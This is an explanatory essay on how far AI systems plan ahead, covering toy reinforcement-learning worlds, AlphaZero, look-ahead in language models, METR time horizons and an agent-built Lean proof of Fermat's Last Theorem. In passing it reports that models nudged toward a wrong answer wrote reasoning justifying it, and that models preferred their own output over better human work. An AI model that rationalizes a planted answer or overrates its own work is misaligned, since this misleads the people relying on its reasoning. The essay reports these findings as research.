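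The researchers generated 1,000 random toy worlds, each with ten situations and two possible actions. An agent learnt about its world from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short bouts of random wandering, then worked out the best policy based on what it had learnt. The researchers scored that policy in the actual toy world with γ = 0.99. In a typical world, agents with a very short planning horizon did badly because they missed later rewards, but agents with the full horizon also did worse than those with an intermediate one. On average, the best planning horizon was much shorter than the scoring horizon, and it grew as the agents had more data.

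The problem is overfitting. A gambler who tries a thousand betting systems on last month's races will find one that would have made a fortune, but it will probably lose money next month. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one policy to consider, which is to take the action with the largest immediate reward. As its horizon lengthens, more policies could be the best one, depending on how the world works. In worlds of this size, the number grows to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With little data, the policy that looks best may do so only by chance.

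Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much an agent can lose this way. With high probability,

loss ≤ R × (H* − H) + 2R × H² × √(L / 2n)

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, H* is the scoring horizon, H is the planning horizon, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. L grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it vanishes when the two horizons match. The second is the loss from relying on a faulty model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon but shrinks only with the square root of the data. To plan ten times as far without increasing the second term, an agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data. Actual losses can be far below this limit, so the figure does not predict how much data an agent will need in practice.

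A shortage of computing can have the same effect as a shortage of data. In another test, the agent had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it, up to a set depth. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples, the agent always earned the most at an intermediate depth, and the best depth rose with the number of samples. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) also found in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may help, especially when the agent sees only part of its situation.

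An agent can therefore care about what happens in year ten and still do better by planning only as far as year two. More data and computing should let an advanced AI plan usefully further ahead than people can, although in chaotic systems such as the weather, even large improvements extend that horizon only slightly.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero was one of the strongest chess programs of its time, but it didn't plan whole games. Chess has fixed rules and no hidden pieces, so it should suit full-horizon planning better than almost any human project. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero learnt chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

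AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each possible move, which reflects how promising the move looks. The other is a value estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). To choose a move, AlphaZero does the following:

1. It starts from the current position and follows a line of play, choosing moves for both sides. It favours moves that have high probabilities, have led to good positions so far, or have had few tries.
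2. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, it stops and asks the network for a value estimate. If the game has already ended, it uses the actual result.
3. It adds that value to the running average for each move along the line. If three lines through a move end in positions worth 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 to the player making it, the move's average is 0.2.
4. It returns to the current position and repeats the process, 800 times per move during training and far more often in matches.
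5. It plays the move it has tried most often, waits for the reply and searches again.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the move probabilities limit how broad the search is, while the value estimates limit how deep it goes. This makes AlphaZero very selective. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion program, examined 70 million. In their 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Silver and colleagues call its approach arguably more "human-like", and it resembles the mixture of search and judgement that psychologists find in people.

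AlphaZero can evaluate a position without playing it out because its network has been trained to predict how games end. Over 44 million games of chess against itself, the network adjusted its value estimates to match the final results and its move probabilities to match what the search had found, so each round of searching improved the estimates that guided the next. AlphaZero therefore does much of its planning before a match begins, but this planning produces an ability to evaluate positions rather than a fixed sequence of moves.

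### What a queen is worth

AlphaZero's value estimate rates a position's intermediate advantage, which is how much it helps towards winning before the win is in sight. This is quite different from counting useful possessions, since sacrificing a queen can improve a player's chances of winning.

Chess players traditionally count a queen as nine points and a rook as five. Suppose White gives up a queen for a rook in an exchange that traps Black's king. From there, White wins nine times in ten and loses the rest. A program that only counts material scores the exchange as a loss of four points for White. On AlphaZero's scale, where +1 is a certain win and −1 is a certain loss, the resulting position is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 to White.

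A chess program that evaluates positions only by counting material can still find a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate if its search reaches the checkmate. If the checkmate lies one ply (one player's move) beyond its search, it keeps the queen. Stockfish was less crude, because it also scored features such as king safety. A program with an accurate value estimate can give up the queen even if its search doesn't reach the checkmate.

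Material counting assigns the queen the same value in every position. AlphaZero's estimate values the queen only by how much it seems to add to the expected result. If the estimate were perfect, AlphaZero could stop searching and take the highest-rated move each time. Choosing one step at a time fails in the problems that Wang and colleagues describe because the score leaves out later consequences, which a perfect value estimate would include.

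Real estimates contain errors. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions cancels out these errors, but that works only for errors that differ from one position to the next. If the network overrated queens everywhere, averaging wouldn't help much, and AlphaZero would give them up too rarely.

### Planning in levels

Ana has to order some machines years before she uses them, so she can't run her company entirely like AlphaZero. But she can make a rough plan for the whole venture and fill in the details of each stage as she reaches it.

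Dividing a task into stages can save an enormous amount of work. A task of 100 steps with ten options at each has 10^100 possible sequences, more than any computer could ever check. If the agent can divide it into 20 stages of five steps, with a clear target for each stage, it has to consider only 20 × 10^5 sequences, or two million, which a computer could check in a fraction of a second.

It is hard to choose stages that fit together. Bylander mentions research on a property called *downward refinement*, which a problem has if the agent can fill in the details of every coarse plan. Without it, an agent might complete four stages and find that the fourth has left it unable to do the fifth. NASA had a milder problem of this kind with its first Apollo spacecraft, which could not dock with a lander.

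Some tasks are easier to plan because they have a halfway point from which the agent can reach any goal. To rearrange several stacks of blocks, for example, an agent can put every block on the table, even if that looks like a step backwards, and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. No block has to move more than twice, and a computer can work out the moves quickly. Planning becomes hard if the agent needs the *shortest* sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find.

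### What more intelligence can buy

Intelligence helps most with the parts of planning that depend on judgement. A more capable agent could build a more accurate model from the same data, recognise promising positions sooner and find better places to divide a task. It could also invent faster search methods, though a breakthrough in theory may change little in practice. In 2026 a new algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for such problems in practice.

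Thinking for longer before the start also has limits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that when an agent sees only part of its situation, even unlimited computing in advance probably wouldn't let it follow the best policy efficiently in every case. It would need either too much memory to store the policy or too much computing while acting. An agent might still do perfectly well with a very good but imperfect policy, which is presumably what an advanced AI would use.

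Intelligence also can't supply facts that don't exist yet or that nobody has observed. An agent can get some of these facts early, for example by running a test, and it can make others matter less. Ana could reserve both sites before the city chooses between them. But an agent has to act to do either, and it can't settle the steps that depend on the results until it has seen them.

A superb planner in 1961 might have chosen the small lunar lander at once, because the physics that favoured it was well understood. But the planner could not have picked the exact spot where Armstrong landed, because no camera had yet been close enough to show the boulders.

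## How deeply do language models look ahead?

AlphaZero looks ahead because its designers gave it a search procedure. Large language models, which power chatbots and most AI agents, have no built-in search. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

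A language model can work out later steps during a single pass through its layers, where researchers can detect them only indirectly. It can also write its plan down. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model can keep working for much longer than one pass allows.

### Twenty-seven models play four-in-a-row

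Chen and colleagues studied written planning with four-in-a-row, the game in which psychologists had estimated that people search 4 to 6 plies ahead. They ran a tournament of 27 language models in which every pair played four games, 1,404 in all. They then analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full traces they could read. The analysis leaves out the strongest closed models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

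GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. Suppose a trace mentions square A, followed by two possible replies by the opponent, and square B with no continuation. The tree has two branches at the first ply, and only A's branch continues to a second. The researchers told GPT-5 to include only moves that are named in the trace. A person transcribed 140 traces by hand, and GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of cases and matched completely in 75 per cent. The typical mismatch was a single move.

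The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, which is less than one move by each player. Individual models averaged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Models that wrote out larger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won more when the researchers set it to reason for longer.

The advantage seems to come from breadth, meaning the number of first moves a model considers. Once the researchers accounted for breadth, depth no longer predicted winning. This comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and depth and breadth tended to rise together. But *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much smaller models that learnt to solve puzzles through reinforcement learning, which rewards success. As training went on, their written searches grew broader, while the maximum depth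 stayed roughly flat.

A model might also write out a long sequence of moves and then not use it to choose. Suppose move A makes three in a row and looks worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply cuts that to 1. Move B looks worth only 3 points, but the best reply leaves 2. B is better once the replies are counted, but a model that judges only the position right after its own move would choose A, even if it had written out the replies.

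Chen and colleagues wrote programs that choose in each of these ways, gave them the trees from the traces, and tested how well they predicted the models' moves. For all 13 models with enough data, the program that ignored everything after the first ply predicted moves better than the one that used the whole tree. Only the first-ply program was right on 1,236 turns, and only the whole-tree program was right on 512. A third program could give deeper moves any weight from 0 to 1, and the weight that predicted best was close to 0 for every model. In the earlier study of people playing the same game, a program that searched ahead predicted moves better than one that didn't.

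These programs score positions using features that psychologists chose with human players in mind, which could have put deep search at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with a more neutral set. The first-ply program still fitted every model better, but the best weight for deeper moves rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and for GPT-OSS-120B at both of its effort settings. This suggests that at least some models may make limited use of what they write about later moves.

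### Cutting paragraphs out of the reasoning

The researchers also edited the traces of three models, had each model choose its move again based on the edited trace, and counted how often the move changed.

| What the researchers did to the trace | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| Removed the final statement of the decision | 0 to 2.1% |
| Removed that statement and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 0 to 1.2% |
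| Removed that statement and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0 to 60.2% |
| Did the same, then put back paragraphs that mention only first moves | 2.5 to 4.5% |
| Also put back paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 2.1 to 3.7% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the model's choice, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changes which move it picks. But nearly all of the effect comes from the paragraphs about the first ply.

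A weakness of this test is that when the researchers put back the first-ply paragraphs, they may also have put back results of the deeper search. For example, a trace might contain an analysis showing that the opponent has no good reply, followed by the conclusion that the square looks strong. That conclusion mentions only the first move, so the researchers may have counted it as first-ply. The fitted programs avoid this problem because they score the positions themselves and don't use the trace's conclusions, so the two tests together make a stronger case than either would alone.

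Written look-ahead can also be wrong about the board and still end in a good move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained to play noughts and crosses. In one game, the model wrote out a sensible plan (take this square, force the opponent to block, then win) and played the best move, but in the same plan it miscounted the pieces and got the rows wrong. In another game, it miscounted both the noughts and the empty squares and again played the best move. The model may have responded to familiar patterns in the prompt and relied little on the written plan.

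### How fair is the comparison with people?

The two depth figures come from different methods. Psychologists inferred the human figure from the moves people made, so it can include steps that people would not have mentioned if asked. The figure for language models counts only moves that appear in the text and leaves out any look-ahead inside the network. A fairer test would infer both depths from the moves made, or ask people to think aloud and count the moves they name. Either test might narrow the gap between 1.78 and "4 to 6", perhaps by a lot.

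The finding that deeper moves hardly affect the models' choices is more robust because it doesn't rely on the human figure, but it may depend on which models the researchers studied. None of the 14 is newer than 2025, and the strongest closed models of that year are missing. Summaries of models' reasoning are a poor substitute for full traces. *TsuGO* (2026), which extracts search trees from models' reasoning about whether groups of stones can survive in Go, analyses summaries but warns against comparing their size with that of full traces.

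Ignoring deep lines may also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's imagined positions may become less reliable the further ahead it looks, so using them could do more harm than good. The agents in Jiang and colleagues' toy worlds did better with a shorter planning horizon for much the same reason. If a model misdescribes the current board, as the noughts-and-crosses player did, its prediction of the board three moves later is probably not worth relying on.

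### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence of planning inside a network comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was already considering rhymes, though it writes one token at a time and could have waited until the end of the line to look for one.

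They then suppressed the signal for "rabbit", which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, they added a signal for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found signals for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some.

The experiments that altered the signals are stronger evidence of planning than the discovery that "rabbit" was there. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Researchers could easily predict its future output, but it isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

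In one simple test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it has to anticipate "accountant". Of five open Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Switching off its internal signals for the planned word made it worse at this. Strengthening the same signals in smaller models made them better at it, so they seem to have a weak version of the mechanism.

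Couplets are harder because the planned word comes much later. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme early, but they seldom fit the rest of the line to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models of every family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but it had almost no effect in any other model. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, which they could still access while writing the second. A good rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model chose it in advance.

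Hidden planning may also affect longer answers. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning that justified it. The wrong answer must already have been influencing the models when they began to write that reasoning.

### How far ahead the network's signals reach

How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured how much information their activity before writing carried about their state at each later token. When the models wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. When they had to find a path through a network of points, it stayed high for later points on the path. In the shorter puzzles, the early activity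 carried more information about the second intermediate point than the first, which is consistent with the models working backwards from the goal.

Each path puzzle had two correct routes and one false one. In the shorter puzzles, the early activity of a model trained in the standard way held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't use as about the false one. In longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. These small models therefore tracked alternatives to some extent, but less as the routes grew longer.

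In calculation tasks, a language model often doesn't have the answer until it has written out almost all the steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained a small program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its reasoning. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The model had the whole sequence from the start, but when it had one digit left to count, the program's predictions were still no better than chance. Once the model had counted that digit, the program was right about 97 per cent of the time. On general-knowledge questions, the program could often predict the answer early, but those early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when asked to reply without reasoning.

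A model may commit to a plan as it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two small models guess the heights of 60 random people in the UK, one after another. The network's activity was a poor predictor of guesses far ahead. But it predicted a number eight tokens away better as the list grew, and for one model it eventually explained nearly all of the variation. Yan and colleagues argue that models plan better once the text contains more of their own writing, which is more familiar to them than a person's prompt. A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive, since the researchers had each model always choose its most likely next token. In that case the activity would predict later numbers because they followed a simple pattern, as it would if the model were counting in twos.

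### How many steps fit into one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle to test how many dependent steps a network can complete without writing anything, which rhymes and heights don't reveal. The puzzle can be pictured as a town with several roads leading out of it, each passing through the same number of villages. The model gets a jumbled list of which places are neighbours, along with the name of the last village on one road, and has to name the first village on that road without writing down any reasoning. All the roads look alike near the town, so the model has to trace the right one back from its far end, and each extra village adds a step.

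A very small network trained only on this puzzle managed three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five after extra training. GPT-5.4, a much newer model that the researchers couldn't train, managed seven when the prompt included worked examples. These figures are generous, because the researchers counted any score reliably better than guessing as a success.

The difficulty seems to lie mainly in learning the method. Models trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. When the researchers taught a model to write out the route backwards, it solved puzzles of 20 steps, the most they tested, after only 20 rounds of training.

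Different training can raise the limit considerably. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite earlier work in which small networks trained on a mix of short and long puzzles handled at least 15 steps in one pass. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (November 2026) found that adding a simple extra training objective let models complete at least five times as many steps without writing them down. It concludes that the earlier limits reflected how the models had been trained, not how much the networks could compute. A network with a fixed number of layers must still have a limit, but it is higher than the first experiments suggested.

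Models have also been improving at unwritten reasoning in general. According to *Think Fast* (2026), leading models can now do tasks without writing any reasoning that would take people minutes, and the length of such tasks has doubled roughly every year since 2019. But these lengths are based on how long the tasks take people, so they can't be converted into how many steps ahead the models look.

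### Long plans on paper

Models can look much further ahead when they write. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) compared language models with classical planners, which are programs built for the fully predictable problems that Bylander analysed. The researchers created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight families drawn from an international planning competition. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering goods and running a lift, and some block puzzles had up to 477 blocks.

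Each language model received a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other families and a list of common mistakes. It had to produce the whole plan without tools, and a separate program checked every step. Any valid plan counted, even a needlessly long one. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

The researchers also gave the models a version of each task in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. A model that relied on knowing what "truck" or "load" means would do worse on this version, but a classical planner would be unaffected.

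| Planner | Tasks solved with ordinary names | Tasks solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows how outdated it is to say that language models cannot plan. Several influential papers argued this a few years ago, and the bottom two rows suggest why the view was popular.

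Names still help, though the best model depends on them much less than the older ones do. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6 per cent fewer tasks without the names, while DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41 per cent fewer. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the families anyway, for example by working out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped it there. But it never identified the other four families, and it solved only seven fewer tasks across those four combined.

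The models did best on tasks that repeat the same pattern of actions. In one family of such tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a family about rover exploration, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners also used far less computation, often finding a plan within seconds on one ordinary processor.

Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a lift. A planner can produce a plan that long without searching 1,729 steps ahead, because it can repeat the same few actions to fetch each passenger in turn and take them to the right floor. In the block puzzles, Gemini often used the familiar shortcut of putting every block on the table first.

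Models can also fail at long plans that need no search. For *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between. The player only has to keep moving in one direction, but GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

Monti and colleagues suggest that the models may miscount the squares, because a small chance of a mistake at each square builds up over a long corridor, as it does over any long fixed plan. Giving models access to a classical planner helped only modestly, perhaps because they still had to describe the corridor to it correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well models keep track of a long sequence than of how well they look ahead.

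### How short look-ahead can produce long plans

Models that barely use the opponent's next move can still write valid plans hundreds of steps long. Newer models partly explain this contrast, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after the models whose traces Chen and colleagues studied. But both experiments included versions of DeepSeek-R1. Its four-in-a-row moves fitted the first-ply program better, yet it solved 157 of the planning tasks, many more than GPT-4.1.

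In four-in-a-row, looking ahead helps only if the player compares the positions at the ends of several lines of play and uses the comparison to choose the first move. A model can write out all those lines and still fail at the comparison. Many of the planning tasks, however, have no opponent and can be solved by a simple method. The model can write a step, update its description of the situation and write the next, so even a long plan may involve only short stretches of look-ahead.

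This complicates the claim that AI works out a whole task before starting. Corrêa and colleagues' tests require a complete plan before the first step, and the best models can produce one when the rules are known and nothing unexpected happens. But they seem to build the plan piece by piece, with few later steps settled inside the network in advance. People planning a day of errands in the Hayes-Roths' study also worked piecemeal and could still have a complete plan before they set off.

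The shallow search in four-in-a-row looks unlike skilled human play. Chen and colleagues compare it to how people play a game that is new to them, except that the models also write out deeper lines of play that they hardly use. The researchers suggest rewarding models in training for using deep look-ahead as well as for winning. If that worked, the difference would fail the gap test, since more training of a suitable kind would turn the shallow planner into a deeper one. This is plausible, because in the results on unwritten steps, a change in training produced a fivefold increase in depth. The newest models in the village puzzle and the planning tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, and models released since then may look further ahead.

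## How do AI agents get through tasks that take people days?

The tests of look-ahead gave a language model a puzzle and recorded its answer. An *AI agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again. Agents now finish software projects that would take a skilled person weeks. An agent might do this by repeatedly doing something useful, checking the result and then deciding what to do next, so finishing a long project doesn't show that it planned weeks ahead.

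### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of the length of task that agents can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *task time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at it:

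1. METR writes software tasks, such as training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. The suite behind its chart up to May 2026 had 228 tasks.
2. Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it uses an expert's figure instead.
3. Each AI attempts the tasks on its own, several times over. METR counts the successes and ignores how long the AI takes.
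4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's successes to the human times.

The formula for the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 8 and β is 1, the time horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same AI would have an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks that take people about 98 minutes.

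This calculation doesn't depend on how the AI decides what to do. Human working time is also a poor guide to how much planning a task requires. Ana's bookkeeper could spend 40 hours typing in old invoices without thinking past the next one, while Ana might choose a factory site in an afternoon based on what she expects in ten years.

An agent's time horizon on METR's chart can grow while its planning horizon stays the same, for example if the agent only gets better at noticing its own mistakes. In the earlier calculation about 100-step tasks, an agent that repaired nine errors in ten could attempt tasks ten times as long.

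### What the chart captures

The time horizons of AI agents have grown quickly. On its 228-task suite, METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled about every 131 days.

The individual figures are less certain than the trend. METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

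Nguyen and Fithian looked at whether human time is the right scale. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AIs and compared that with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on the chart. They also gave each AI a single ability score based on all its attempts. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, so the chart may be best read as a measure of general skill at this kind of software work.

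They also found that in 83 per cent of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. An agent that fails therefore often lacks something the task requires, and random slips probably explain fewer failures than the calculation for 100-step tasks suggests.

Luck may matter more in the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, but only four reliably. The post adds that agents had already managed some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, which was better than their time horizons suggested. Detailed specifications probably help because agents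 can test their work against them at every stage.

METR has since moved to a harder set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on work that needs judgement. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for longer tasks, so an extra hour may add a different amount of difficulty there than it did in the old suite.

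### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

A record of an agent's work can show how the agent organised it, which a time horizon can't. One of the most detailed records comes from August 2026, when agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs, requires every step to be spelled out, and mathematicians had expected translating the proof into Lean's language to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

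People supplied the overall plan. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had already set out. The argument assumes that the theorem is false, builds a curve from the supposed counterexample, and shows that this curve cannot exist. It relies on several large theorems, including Mazur's and Ribet's, and the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng sometimes suggested which of these to work on first. People wrote none of the mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal.

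A published proof is a large head start, because planning in levels works only if the stages fit together. Mathematicians had already worked out the details of these stages, so the agents had good reason to expect to be able to do the same.

The agents divided the work with Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. It keeps a graph with the final theorem at the top, the theorems it depends on below that, and so on down to small statements that one agent can prove. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next, and many could work at once. Anthropic had first tried without the platform, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) attributes the failure of those attempts to agents losing track of dependencies and duplicating each other's work. Because the graph stored this information, an agent could prove its own small statement without keeping track of the other 29,000.

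The agents kept revising the plan as they went. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, includes these cases:

| Day | What the agents expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A planned route would prove a step about modular functions | Another agent found a mistake in the route, and the agent working on the step dropped it |
| 4 | A certain lemma would take days | An agent noticed that the lemma needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had rated at months |
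| 5 | The rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks | The agents finished it that evening |
| 9 | A statement in one branch of the proof was true | An agent found that it was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished the branch within three hours |
| 10 | One step would take weeks | It took 2 hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part |

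The case from day 10 is better evidence that the agents didn't know the steps ahead than a bad time estimate is, since people misjudge how long even familiar jobs take. The agent had already written the proof that contained the hard part, but nobody had planned to use it there. Agents that had worked out the whole task in advance would have expected this, and they would not have built a branch around a false statement. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, and they cluster around notable moments, so they don't show how often the plan changed. But even a handful of such cases is enough to rule out that the agents planned the whole project in advance.

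### Where the feedback came from

Lean accepted or rejected every proof the agents submitted, so an agent could find out whether an approach worked by writing the proof and didn't have to predict it beforehand.

But Lean gives no warning when an agent is trying to prove a false statement, so the agent could waste days on it. To avoid this, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before an agent started on the proof. They sometimes got this wrong. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine, and another agent caught the error by calculating that case. This part of the feedback depended on the agents' judgement, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

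Agents could also abandon a mistaken approach and lose only some time, without affecting the rest of the proof. Even the failed attempts before the switch to Prove2Me supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof (not counting boilerplate code). In the terms used for human planning, the agents were collecting intermediate advantages, and any later step could use any theorem they had proved.

Some of this incremental style is the developers' choice. In an engineering post about another project with many agents, Anthropic describes prompting each agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and keep going. Agents with such instructions will naturally work step by step, so these projects show that the method gets results but are weaker evidence of how a model would organise the work by itself.

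### When looking ahead pays

In Wang and colleagues' controlled link-following experiment, agents did better when they simulated what lay beyond each link than when they took the best-looking one. The researchers also tried choosing the first link for the agents. The methods did about equally well after a good first link, and all of them failed after one that looked good but led nowhere useful. Nearly all the benefit of looking ahead therefore came from avoiding a bad first link.

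Looking ahead helped enough that a small model with 8 billion parameters often beat the much stronger GPT-4o when only the small model did it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may need less help to avoid a bad first step.

This is evidence for foresight, but even the agent that looked ahead replanned after every step. A test of full-horizon planning would need a third agent that wrote a complete plan and followed it without revising it.

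Foresight seems to matter most when one early mistake can ruin the whole attempt, as a wrong first link did. In the Fermat project, a wrong route to a lemma set an agent back perhaps an afternoon. Quick trial and error can replace much of the looking ahead when a program catches agents' mistakes promptly and the agents can undo them.

### Work that no program can mark

Many jobs provide no such feedback along the way. For its November update, METR had models design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at test design, and METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

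The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks came from jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) puts the average score of the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 65 per cent.

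A new round in November included the successors of both models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks were few and came from a single employer, but they resemble ordinary professional work more closely than automatically scored tasks do.

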